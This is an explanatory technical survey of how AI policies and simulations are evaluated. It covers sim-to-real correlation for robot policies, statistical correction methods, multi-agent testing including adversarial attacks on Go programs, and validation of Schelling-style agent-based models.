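SIMPLER did much worse in a comparison from June 2026. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five recent policies on nine tabletop tasks, with 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. (A VLA, or vision-language-action model, turns camera images and written instructions into movements.) The tests changed the lighting and image quality, the layout of objects, the wording of instructions, or the objects themselves. The table shows how well each simulator's ranking of the policies matched the real one, where 1 is a perfect match:

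| Simulator | Vision | Layout | Wording | New objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | not tested | 0.40 |

SIMPLER may have scored lower partly because different policies were tested. The 2024 set ranged from a barely trained network to a finished one, and those are easy to tell apart in almost any simulator. The 2026 set contained only strong, recent policies, which is closer to the choice a developer faces. The robot and tasks also differed. Some of the disagreement may be noise in the real results, since each real score came from about 45 runs, which gives a 50% success rate a margin of error of about 15 points.

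REALM was also the only simulator that ranked the four kinds of change correctly by difficulty. Training the policies briefly on data from REALM raised its average rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.875. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the policies began to fit the simulator too closely and became less sensitive to changes such as new wording.

Simulator results seem to predict real performance much better when the simulator matches the particular robot and room. In *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023), scores on a general benchmark had a correlation of −0.475 with real results, so policies that did better on the benchmark tended to do worse on real robots. Scores from a simulation built to match the real conditions had a correlation of 0.895. *WorldComposer* (2026), which generates simulated copies of real scenes, reports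 a correlation of 0.91 for four policies on three tasks.

*DREAM* (2026) rebuilt two real tasks in simulation and ranked three policies correctly on both, although its simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points too low. Three policies can be ranked in six ways, so random guessing would get both rankings right one time in 36. The result is reasonable evidence that the simulator has some value, but little evidence of how well it would rank ten similar policies.

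### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

If a simulator's success rates are consistently too high or too low, a tester can measure the error on a few real trials and subtract it. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) presents a method based on this idea, called SureSim. It uses prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that combines many easily obtained predictions with a few reliable measurements.

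The tester runs n trials both on the real robot and in simulation, with the same object in the same position, then runs N further trials in simulation only. If yᵢ is the real result of paired trial i, f(xᵢ) is its simulated result, and f(x′ⱼ) is the result of further simulation j, the estimate of real performance is

μ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(x′ⱼ) + (1/n) Σ [yᵢ − f(xᵢ)]

Suppose the paired trials average 0.80 in simulation and 0.70 in reality, and the further simulations average 0.78. The simulator overestimates the score by 0.10 on the paired trials, so the estimate is 0.78 + (0.70 − 0.80) = 0.68. This is lower than the real average of 0.70 because the paired trials were slightly easier than usual, averaging 0.80 in simulation compared with 0.78 for the larger set.

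The correction is useful only if the simulator's error is fairly steady from trial to trial. With many further simulations, the uncertainty depends mainly on the variance of that error, yᵢ − f(xᵢ), rather than on the variance of yᵢ, as it would with real trials alone. A simulator that is always 0.10 too high would therefore be ideal. Random errors would make a simulator useless even if they averaged to zero.

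Badithela and colleagues tried SureSim on a robot arm that had to pick up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They used 60 paired trials at a time and gave partial credit for incomplete successes. In the first experiment, each trial averaged the results from five starting positions. The correlation between simulated and real scores was about 0.7, and 700 further simulations reduced the width of the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. SureSim needed over 25% fewer hardware trials than real testing alone to reach the same precision. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, it needed over 20% fewer.

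In a third experiment, simulation didn't help. The second policy, starting from three easier positions, had an average real score of 0.983, and the correlation between real and simulated scores was about −0.05. The variance of the error was twice the variance of the real scores, so adding the simulator's results would have made the estimate worse. This is discouraging for testing policies that are nearly ready to deploy, because they rarely fail and the simulator would have to predict those few failures correctly.

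SureSim's guarantee also requires the paired trials and the further simulations to come from the same distribution. Badithela and colleagues had no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models, so they took the objects for the further simulations from a public library. In the second experiment, the average simulation score was 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the library objects. If the library objects were simply harder, the estimate of performance on the real objects would be almost 5 points too low.

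### Betting on the next real trial

Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, describe a method that doesn't need paired trials. It tests every possible value m of the robot's true average score by betting against it. Each value starts with a wealth of 1. Before each real trial, the program uses a collection of simulators to choose a stake λ, and after the trial it updates the wealth using the real score y:

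M ← M · [1 + λ(y − m)]

If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the wealth has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The program therefore rules out any value of m for which the wealth reaches 20. The remaining values form a 95% confidence interval, which Chen and Weng call a certificate.

Suppose a robot succeeds in every trial and the program is testing m = 0.5. With a stake of 0.5, each success multiplies the wealth by 1.25, so it takes 14 successes to rule out that value. With a stake of 1, the multiplier is 1.5 and eight successes are enough. A simulator that correctly predicts a high success rate justifies the larger stake. If the simulator is wrong, the program loses its bets and the interval stays wide, but the 95% guarantee still holds because only real results change the wealth. The program also gives more weight to simulators whose predictions have matched the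 real results so far.

The guarantee rests on three assumptions. The real trials must be independent draws from the conditions of interest, the scores must have known limits, and the program must fix each bet before it receives the result. A robot that wears out during the tests would violate the first assumption, as would a tester who chose only easy objects. The tester can check the interval after every trial and stop at any time without losing the guarantee, whereas doing so would invalidate many standard statistical tests.

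Chen and Weng tested the method on artificial data and on results from a wheeled robot, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. Its intervals were on average 51.6% narrower than those of nine other methods, and 32% narrower with 30 trials or fewer. The 51.6% figure excludes SureSim, which they could apply only to the humanoid. For the wheeled and four-legged robots, the "simulators" were sets of made-up probability distributions rather than physics programs, so those results show that the betting works but give little evidence about the value of realistic simulation.

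### Simulators learned from video

Building a physics simulation of a new kitchen or workshop takes a lot of manual work. A world model that learns from video is an alternative. DreamTest used a world model to choose which tests to run, but these newer models replace the simulator itself. The tester supplies a real camera image, the policy chooses an action, and the model generates the images that should follow. The policy then chooses its next action from those images, and the process repeats. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) argues that realistic-looking video is not enough, and that such a model should preserve the ranking of policies, their success and their pattern of risks.

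Simulators already rank robot policies well in some tests. *RoboWorld* (2026) recreated the tests of RoboArena, a public comparison of robot policies on real hardware, and its scores for eight policies had a correlation of 0.989 with the real ones. The comparison took 100 hours on a single high-end graphics processor, and the correlation improved with more trials. *ProWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 with real success rates for three policies on four tasks.

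The most worrying error is invented success, where the robot misses an object but the generated video shows the robot holding it. *GroundedDream* (2026) attributes this to training mainly on successful demonstrations, which gives the model few examples of what happens after a mistake. It found that two other world models overestimated success, especially for weaker policies. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong correlations between simulated and real results on four tasks, but even its simulator gave slightly higher scores than real-world tests.

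*DreamTrue* (2026) measured the size of the error using 240 action sequences from four policies on three two-armed tasks. For an ordinary world model, the line that best fitted the results was

predicted success = 0.919 × true success + 0.087

A policy that actually succeeded 10% of the time would appear to succeed 18% of the time, while one that succeeded 90% of the time would appear to succeed about 91% of the time. Further training to make the generated video follow the robot's actions more closely reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. *ProWorld* reduced invented successes by adding examples of failed interactions to its training data.

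*DreamTrue* and *GroundedDream* both compared their models with physics simulators, so any errors in those simulators would add to the errors they measured. *DreamTrue* also used fixed action sequences, so its test doesn't show how errors would build up as a policy reacted to false images. An average error of 7 points may be acceptable for choosing between early versions of a policy, but it is far too large for checking whether a policy fails once in 1,000 attempts. False successes would also hide the failures that a safety tester is looking for.

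### Simulated road users

For driverless cars, the hardest thing to simulate is the behaviour of other people. The simplest approach is log replay, in which the simulator plays back recorded traffic and puts the car under test in place of the recorded driver. The other road users move realistically, but they cannot react to what the car does.

Replaying recorded traffic works only while the tested car behaves like the recorded driver. Suppose the recorded driver and the car 20 metres behind were both travelling at 15 metres per second. If the tested car brakes for a hazard at 3 metres per second squared, the replayed car behind will continue at its recorded speed and hit it about 3.7 seconds later. A real driver would probably have slowed down, so the test penalises a cautious policy for a crash that the simulator caused.

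Replay can also make a policy look better than it is. Suppose the recorded driver pushed into a line of traffic and the car behind braked to make room. A tested car that hesitates will still have a gap to enter, because the replayed car brakes whether or not anyone has pulled out. On a real road, the gap might never have opened. Log replay can therefore rank policies wrongly, since it favours those that drive like the recorded driver.

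Reactive agents solve part of this problem. The simplest follow a formula that sets a vehicle's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead. They brake when the tested car brakes, but they behave more uniformly than real drivers and seldom make the mistakes that cause accidents. Newer ones are neural networks that learn from recorded traffic and can produce several plausible responses to the same situation.

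The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition that the driverless-car company Waymo launched in 2023, measures how realistically simulated road users behave. Each entry receives about one second of recorded traffic and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The organisers compare these with the rest of the recording, using measures such as speed, acceleration, distance to other road users, collisions and whether vehicles stay on the road. For each measure, they make a histogram of the simulated values and use it to estimate the probability of the recorded value. If half of the simulated speeds fall in the same bin as the recorded speed, that speed scores about 0.5. A model that always predicts the same future scores badly whenever the real driver did something else, so the competition rewards a realistic range of behaviour.

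A high score is good evidence that simulated traffic resembles ordinary traffic, but weaker evidence that simulated drivers would respond realistically to an unusual car, because the recordings show only how people responded to the driver who was there. Rare behaviour also has little effect on the score. A model could score well while producing far too few drivers who run red lights, and a crash rate estimated with that model would be too low.

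## How are several reinforcement learning agents tested together?

Testers of a warehouse robot team judge every robot, whereas testers using a driving simulator judge one car and treat the other road users as background. Testing the warehouse robots one at a time would miss problems such as two robots blocking a doorway because each is waiting for the other to go first.

The number of situations to test grows quickly with the size of the team. If each of five robots can be in any of ten positions, testing each robot separately in every position takes 50 runs. Testing every pair takes 1,000, because there are ten pairs with 100 arrangements each. All five together have 10⁵, or 100,000, arrangements, and a sixth robot raises this to a million. Tests of pairs would find a collision between two robots but could miss a jam that involves three.

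Some of these faults don't belong to any one policy. Gross, Betten and Spieker define a coordination failure as one caused by incompatible choices, even though each agent acts on its own value estimates. Such failures are hard to catch with methods that check agents separately. Marzari and Marchesini, in their work on policies with memory, count a team as failing if at least one agent breaks its own requirement. This lets a computer check the agents in parallel, and it suits a rule such as "never drive into a shelf". It is less suited to a rule that two robots must not enter a doorway together, because entering may be the right choice for either robot alone.

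### Partners from another training run

Agents that learn together also learn each other's habits. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor and can pass only if both keep left or both keep right. Either convention works, and a pair that trains together will settle on one. If a company trains six pairs separately, suppose three pairs learn to keep left and three learn to keep right.

Testers call it self-play when agents run with partners from their own training run, and cross-play when they mix agents from different runs. If J(i, j) is the score when a robot from run i meets one from run j, the averages over n runs are

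self-play = (1/n) Σᵢ J(i, i)

cross-play = 1/(n(n − 1)) Σ J(i, j), summed over all i ≠ j

In the corridor, every robot succeeds with its own partner, so the self-play success rate is 100%. Each robot shares a convention with the robots from only two of the other five runs, so the cross-play success rate is 40%. Failed meetings come from mismatched conventions, so examining either robot alone would reveal no fault.

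Hu, Lerer and colleagues measured this effect in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) using Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and exchange a limited number of hints. Agents trained by a standard self-play method scored about 24 out of 25 with their usual partners but only about 2.5 with agents from other training runs, because they had developed private codes that those agents didn't understand.

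The remedy they proposed, other-play, randomly relabels things the game treats alike, such as the card colours, for one of the partners during training. A code that depends on a particular colour then stops working. Combined with an extra training task, this raised the cross-play score to about 22 with almost no loss in self-play. In the corridor, other-play would swap left and right at random for one robot. Neither convention would then work more than half the time, so training would favour a rule that works with or without the swap, such as making the robot that entered last back out.

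A good cross-play score is evidence only about partners like the ones in the test. Agents from the same training program may share habits that people or another company's robots lack. The number of possible teams also grows quickly, and ten policies for each of three roles already make 1,000.

### Opponents trained to win

A tester can find out how badly an agent can do by training an opponent to beat it, whereas a partner from another run makes the agent fail only by accident. The tester freezes the agent, called the victim, and uses RL to train an adversary that earns reward for winning. The adversary can only take actions that any player could take, so it can't tamper with the victim's sensors or weights.

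Gleave and colleagues introduced this approach in 2020 with simulated humanoid robots that had learned by self-play. In such games, an adversary can often win just by provoking small changes in the victim's movements. But those victims played below human level, so their weakness might have come from a lack of skill.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. With no search, it plays about as well as a top-100 European player, and with 4,096 visits it is much stronger than any human.

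The adversary started with random weights and played against progressively stronger versions of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict the replies. This requires running the network on any position, but not seeing its weights.

The resulting adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and its training used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and trained a new adversary against the modified program. This one got KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones, and KataGo failed to detect that the group was about to be captured. The new adversary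 won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move.

Both adversaries beat KataGo, which beats professionals, yet they lose to human amateurs. The ring attack also worked against other leading Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out.

### Trying to repair the Go programs

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to start a small share of KataGo's training games from hand-made positions containing the ring attack. For the second, the researchers alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the third, they built a Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the original design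 caused the weakness.

They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. The table also includes a result for the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, taken from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI.

| Defence | New attack | Victim's visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
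| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
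| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, but none of them removed the weakness. The separately trained adversary beat the nine-round program at 512 visits, which is still a high level of play, but almost always lost at 4,096. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. Human players find these variations similar and equally easy to counter.

After nine rounds, the defended program beat every earlier adversary at normal levels of search. A team that used only those adversaries as a fixed test suite would have wrongly reported a successful repair. The adversary that won 81% of games against the defended program needed less than 5% of the computing used to train that program. A repair therefore needs testing against an opponent trained after the repair, as well as against the ones that prompted it.

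Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that neither copy would create. The failure of the vision transformer supports this, since it ruled out the original network design as the sole explanation. They suggest training against a more varied population of opponents but did not test this.

In 2026, people were still beating Go programs. In July, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a match against KataGo by two games to one (전자신문, 2026). He won through strong play, helped by a head start of two stones, worth about 17 points, and a limit of 20 seconds per move for KataGo, according to an account of the second game (羊城晚报, 2026). In August, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that a person could beat the best programs by playing deliberate nonsense, even after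 giving the program a head start of nine stones (凤凰网, 2026). His remark isn't a controlled test, but it fits the earlier experiments in which human experts copied the attacks.

### What a good average leaves out

KataGo's record against ordinary opponents was excellent evidence that it would beat more of them, but very poor evidence of how it would do against the worst possible opponent. Game theorists measure that worst case as exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent scores against an agent than it would if both sides played perfectly. If two players take each colour equally often, perfect play gives each of them half the points, so an adversary that wins 97% of games proves an exploitability of at least 47 percentage points. A failed attempt to train an adversary proves much less, because a better adversary may exist.

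How much such attacks matter depends on which other agents the system will meet. An attacker needs either many days of computing and access to the victim's network, or a copy of an attack that someone else has found. A warehouse robot working among cooperative agents may never face such an opponent, but a trading program or a military drone probably would. Go should also have been an easy case for robustness, since the rules allow few moves at each turn and agents train entirely by playing against an opponent.

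The weakness extends beyond Go. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studied an adversary that blocks some of an agent's available actions, in seven environments including small poker games. Blocking well-chosen actions did 2.2 times as much harm as blocking random ones in a poker game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. Further training did not restore the agents' performance.

A single adversary usually learns only one strategy, so a tester may need several adversaries. *Diversity-oriented testing for competitive game agent via constraint-guided adversarial agent training* (2025) trains opponents under constraints that push them towards different strategies. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which uses quality-diversity search instead of a trained opponent to find a varied set of game situations in which the policy does badly.

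### Disturbing one member of a team

Cooperative teams have no opponent to train, so some testers interfere with the team itself. *Enhancing multi-agent system testing with diversity-guided exploration and adaptive critical state exploitation* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced MASTest, which changes agents' actions at critical moments and looks for failures that follow. It favours tests that produce unfamiliar behaviour, which it measures both for individual agents and for the team. The two measures can differ, for example when two robots each follow a familiar route but arrive at a junction together for the first time.

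Ma and colleagues tried MASTest on a navigation task and on the combat game StarCraft II. Compared with other methods, it increased the average distance between failure scenarios by 30% to 104% in navigation and by 74% to 370% in StarCraft II. It also found more distinct patterns of failure. These figures measure variety, so they don't show how often the teams would fail without interference.

Another method, RTCA, by Zhou and colleagues, disturbs what agents observe. According to Gross, Betten and Spieker, RTCA first searches for the agents whose mistakes would hurt the team most and for the combination of actions that would do the most damage. It then adds noise to those agents' observations to push them towards those actions. A team of five has ten possible pairs to disturb. It may cope easily with noise in most of them but fail when the noise affects the two robots that guard an exit.

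Both methods can show how well a team copes with a faulty sensor or a member that makes a mistake. They give less direct evidence about teams whose members all work normally, because the tester has caused the mistake. To test for ordinary coordination failures, the tester has to choose the starting situation and then let the agents act without interference.

### Agents that expect different results

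DisQ, by Gross, Betten and Spieker, chooses starting situations for tests by comparing the agents' predictions. It applies to agents that learn Q-values, which are estimates of future reward. If the agents share one reward, their estimates for the same situation should roughly match, so a large difference suggests a problem.

Let Qᵢᵐᵃˣ(s) be the highest Q-value that agent i assigns to any of its actions in state s, based on what it can observe. DisQ adds up the differences between all pairs of agents:

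D(s) = Σ |Qᵢᵐᵃˣ(s) − Qⱼᵐᵃˣ(s)|, summed over all pairs i < j

Suppose three robots predict rewards of 100, 90 and 20 from the same starting state. The pairwise differences are 10, 80 and 70, which add up to D = 160. DisQ runs the episode only if D exceeds a threshold λ. To set λ, the tester runs 25 ordinary episodes and takes the 90th percentile of D across their starting states. Deciding whether to run an episode takes one calculation per agent and no simulation. Any search method can supply the candidate starting states, including random testing and the kind of genetic search that STARLA uses for single agents.

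The experiments covered four tasks. In Simple Spread, agents must cover a set of landmarks without colliding. In Speaker Listener, one agent tells another which landmark to visit. In the other two, agents collect coins, or a knight and a wizard fight zombies. Failures were again episodes with rewards at or below the 5th percentile for random testing. The table shows the percentage of executed tests that failed, for agents that each trained their own network:

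| Task | Random | Random with DisQ | Genetic | Genetic with DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker Listener | 5.0 | 11.4 | 10.8 | 22.7 |
| Simple Spread, 2 agents | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.0 | 20.3 |
| Simple Spread, 3 agents | 5.0 | 8.4 | 13.0 | 11.7 |
| Coin Collector | 5.6 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 4.9 |
| Knight Wizard Zombies | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 5.5 |

DisQ's main advantage is that it runs fewer episodes. In Speaker Listener, genetic search with DisQ found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes, while genetic search alone found 2,691 in 25,000. DisQ therefore found about twice as many failures per episode, which is useful when the simulator is slow. A tester with a fast simulator might prefer the larger total.

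The results were less consistent when the agents shared a single network. In Simple Spread with three agents, DisQ lowered the failure rate from 5.0% to 3.4% for random testing and from 20.7% to 5.9% for genetic search. It also worked poorly on some partly trained agents, whose Q-values were not yet reliable.

DisQ checks only the first state, so it misses disagreements that develop later. In Simple Spread with two separately trained agents, 22% of failures began with disagreement above the threshold. In another 60%, disagreement crossed the threshold only during the episode, and in 18% it never did. In the zombie game, most failures never crossed it. DisQ can also miss failures where the agents agree but are wrong. For example, a robot that keeps left and one that keeps right may both expect to pass safely, so DisQ would not flag their meeting for testing.

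A low reward doesn't show whether one agent or the team's coordination was at fault, so Gross, Betten and Spieker checked how often agents collided in failed episodes of Simple Spread. When the agents had been trained separately, they collided in 48% of failed episodes and 22% of the rest. Low reward is therefore a sign of poor coordination, but about half of the failures involved no collision, and some of the collisions may have been one agent's fault.

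### Unequal results within a team

A team can earn a high total reward while one member does nothing or does most of the work. Wang and Xie (2026), in *FairTest*, search for such episodes using Jain's fairness index. If agent i collects a total reward of xᵢ and there are N agents, the index is

J = (Σ xᵢ)² / (N · Σ xᵢ²)

With rewards of 5, 5 and 5, the index is 225 / (3 × 75) = 1. With 5, 5 and 0, it is 100 / (3 × 50) = 0.67, and if one agent gets everything, it is 0.33. FairTest counts a failure when the index is at or below a threshold, which was 0.67 or 0.80 depending on the task.

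FairTest evolves new episodes from earlier ones. It prefers episodes that a classifier predicts will be unfair and episodes in which the agents' choices were nearly tied. In a game where three predators chase one prey, it found an average of 4,523 unfair episodes per run with one training method. Random testing found 883, and MASTest, which was designed to find other kinds of failure, found 50.

However, the comparison may not be equal. Wang and Xie give every method a budget of 18,000 episodes, but FairTest reported 20,592 failures per run in a food-gathering game. Each of its three rounds also begins with 7,500 random episodes, 22,500 in total, so the budget can't include everything FairTest ran. The classifier's accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because its inputs include the rewards used to calculate the fairness index.

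Whether an unfair episode matters depends on what the rewards represent. If they represent workload, one robot may wear out early. If they represent waiting times at traffic lights, drivers on one road may wait longer than others. The index also does not reflect the size of the rewards. Three robots that each earn the same tiny reward get a perfect score, so testers also have to measure performance.

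### Swarms of any size

A company may test a swarm of 20 robots and later deploy 200. In parameterised verification, testers try to prove a property for every number of agents at once. They look for a swarm size called a cutoff. If the property holds for a swarm of that size, it holds for all larger swarms too.

Suppose identical robots use a doorway with a sensor that reads "busy" when a robot or a person is there. A robot may wait at any time, and the requirement is that no two robots collide. If two robots collide in a run with 50, deleting the other 48 from the record leaves a possible run in which the same two still collide. Any "busy" reading that the deleted robots caused could have come from a person, and any "clear" reading is still correct with fewer robots present. So a proof that two robots never collide also rules out collisions among any larger number of robots.

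The argument works because the extra robots can't do anything to the chosen pair that the environment couldn't already do. *Parameterised verification for multi-agent systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2016) gives formal conditions of this kind under which a cutoff exists. Without such conditions, a series of successful checks can mislead. For example, if a floor panel breaks under the weight of ten robots but not nine, every check from one robot to nine will pass. Apt and Kozen proved in 1986 that no algorithm can decide, for every system, whether a property holds for every number of components.

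Learned policies seldom meet these conditions. The usual methods need agents with a finite number of states, but a neural network may respond to continuous distances and speeds. A larger swarm can also produce observations that are impossible in a smaller one. A robot trained with four neighbours may behave differently when 30 surround it, and deleting 26 of them from the record would change what the robot saw and therefore what it did.

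## How are agent-based models validated when the outcome is emergent?

An agent-based model has to represent a population well enough for someone to rely on its output, and the output of interest is usually something that none of its rules mentions. The best-known example is a model of segregation that the economist Thomas Schelling first described in 1969. Benenson and Hatna (2009), in *The Third State of the Schelling Model of Residential Dynamics*, set out its standard rules:

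1. A city is a grid of cells. Each cell is empty or holds one person, who is blue or green. The two groups are equal in size and start in random positions.
2. Each person looks at the eight surrounding cells and works out q, the share of their neighbours who have their own colour.
3. If q is below a threshold τ, the person moves to the nearest empty cell where q would be at least τ.

Schelling placed dimes and pennies on squared paper and moved any coin unless more than a third of its neighbours were of its own kind. A coin with eight neighbours therefore needs at least three like itself. In a random mixture, a coin has two or fewer with probability 37/256, so only about 14% of the coins need to move at first. But each move changes both the old and the new neighbourhood, which can leave other coins with too few like neighbours. The dimes and pennies end up largely separated, although the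 rule doesn't require any coin to have a majority of its own kind around it.

*The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience* (Boke, Sorochkin and colleagues, 2025) measures the result by averaging q over everyone to get Q, then calculating S = 2Q − 1. With two equal groups, S is about 0 for a random mixture and 1 for complete separation.

### What "only by simulation" rules out

The philosopher Mark Bedau calls a property of a whole system weakly emergent if it follows from the complete facts about the parts but can be derived from them only by simulation. *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* illustrates this with the Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. One pattern of five live cells grows chaotically and then settles down after 1,103 steps, and the only way to find that out is to run every step, even on a faster computer.

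As with teams of robots, a tester therefore can't approve a model by inspecting its agents one at a time. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports that some philosophers object that the definition describes the limits of our knowledge and not the system, but the tester has to run the model whether or not they are right.

A weakly emergent system can still be predictable. Bedau describes two variants of the Game of Life with slightly different rules. In one, every starting pattern he considers shrinks to a few small remnants, and in the other, nearly every pattern spreads over the whole grid. Predicting the exact arrangement still takes a simulation, but a few trial runs are enough to learn the typical behaviour. Most claims people want from an agent-based model are statistical in this way. For example, a housing department can use a prediction of how segregated a city will become without knowing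 where each resident will live.

Mathematicians have also proved what typically happens in some versions of Schelling's model. Barmpalias, Elwes and Lewis-Pye (2013), in *Digital morphogenesis via Schelling segregation*, put people on a large ring, where each person's neighbourhood includes themselves and the w nearest people on each side. Unhappy people of opposite colours swap places. For large w, the outcome depends on τ as follows:

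| Required share τ | Typical final state |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.353 | Almost nobody ever moves |
| Between 0.353 and 0.5 | Single-colour stretches whose length grows exponentially with w |
| Exactly 0.5 | Much shorter stretches, of length around w² at most |
| Above 0.5 | Complete separation |

Between 0.353 and 0.5, raising τ makes the stretches shorter, so more intolerance produces less segregation. A tester who assumed the opposite would report a bug in a correct program. Intuition had misled researchers before. *An Analysis of One-Dimensional Schelling Segregation* (2012), which proved the result for 0.5, found a nearly integrated final state, whereas earlier approximate analyses had pointed to society-wide segregation. For a two-dimensional grid, *Exponential Segregation in a Two-Dimensional Schelling Model with Tolerant Individuals* (2015) proved that large single-colour regions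 form when τ is slightly below 0.5. These theorems give programmers known answers to test their code against, but only for very simple cities.

### Checking the program

Code verification starts with cases that a person can work out by hand. For Schelling's model, a unit test might place three blue and five green neighbours around a blue person and check that the program returns q = 0.375. Another test might use an extreme setting, such as τ = 0, where nobody should move. The number of blue people should stay constant at every setting, and S should start near 0.

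Small ambiguities in a model's rules need their own tests. Benenson and Hatna point out that in some papers a person moves when q, the fraction of like neighbours, is below the threshold τ, while in others a person also moves when q equals τ. With τ = 0.25, the two rules give different results for anyone with exactly two like neighbours out of eight. They avoid the problem by choosing thresholds between the possible values of q, such as 0.3125 for "at least three of eight". The standard rules also don't specify what an unhappy person does when no empty cell is good enough.

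They found a larger discrepancy in the version distributed with NetLogo, a popular modelling program. In that version, unhappy people moved to any empty cell without checking whether they would be happy there, and at high thresholds the pattern never settled.

A monitor inside the simulation could catch such a departure on the first bad move. Niazi, Hussain and Kolberg (2017), in *Verification & Validation of Agent Based Simulations*, propose adding a second set of agents, called a virtual overlay multi-agent system (VOMAS), that only observe events. Some record chosen quantities, and others check invariants, conditions that should never fail during a run. The modellers write the invariants with subject experts. In Schelling's model, an overlay agent could check every move and log a violation whenever someone arrived at a cell with q below τ.

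An invariant is reliable only if the expert has a good reason for it. In one example from Niazi and colleagues, the invariant is that the wolves in a model of wolves and sheep must never all die. Real predators sometimes die out, so a violation could mean a bug, an unsuitable setting or a correct result that the expert hadn't expected. *Towards A Novel Unified Framework* (Niazi, 2017) also applies the approach to models of forest fires and sensor networks.

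Independent reimplementation can find misunderstandings that the original programmer also built into the tests. Wilensky and Rand (2007), in *Making Models Match*, define replication as building a new working program from the description of an existing model. They list six ways the two can differ: time, hardware, programming language, toolkit, algorithms and people. A new team writing in a new language provides a much stronger check than the original author running the old program on a new computer. They also noted that other people had replicated very few of the thousands of published agent-based models.

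Comparing two models that were built separately is harder. Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996) called this "docking", after spacecraft, in *Aligning Simulation Models*. One model was Axelrod's simulation of culture, in which villages on a grid copy traits from their neighbours, more often from those already similar to them. The other was Sugarscape, a much larger model whose inhabitants also move, eat, trade and fight. The team stopped Sugarscape's inhabitants from moving, put one in every cell and gave them Axelrod's copying rule. They then compared how many distinct cultures survived in each model.

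Two random models will rarely give identical numbers, so the team had to decide what would count as agreement. Wilensky and Rand describe three standards from this work:

- Numerical identity: both programs produce exactly the same numbers.
- Distributional equivalence: statistical tests can't tell the two sets of results apart.
- Relational alignment: the results move in the same direction when an input changes.

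Axtell and colleagues aimed for distributional equivalence. They compared nine combinations of settings, with ten runs of each, and found no significant difference in any test. This is limited evidence of equivalence, because with ten runs per model such a test would miss a difference of one standard deviation about half the time. They used 40 runs for a further comparison of grid sizes. They had also left one difference between the models in place because it seemed minor, but they report that it did affect the comparison. Sugarscape activated everyone once per round, whereas Axelrod's program picked a villager at random each time, so some acted twice and others not at all.

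According to *Mandating Code Disclosure is Unnecessary* (2021), docking also showed that the villages' fixed positions were an important reason why many cultures survived. The same paper argues that strict verification doesn't require access to a model's original code, since an independent team can rebuild the model from its description. That works only if the description is complete, and the standard description of Schelling's model is incomplete.

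### How many runs, and at which settings?

One run of a random model is one sample. Suppose 20 runs of Schelling's model, each with a different random seed, give an average S of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.08. The 95% confidence interval for the average is 0.50 ± 2.09 × 0.08/√20, or 0.46 to 0.54. More runs would narrow this interval, but a real city has only one history, so modelers should compare its S with the spread of individual runs, roughly 0.33 to 0.67. The average can also be misleading when runs split between two outcomes. If half end at 0.1 and half at 0.7, the average is 0.4, although no run ends near that value.

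Sensitivity analysis measures how much the result depends on each setting. A common measure is the share of the variance in S that a setting X explains by itself:

Var(E[S | X]) / Var(S)

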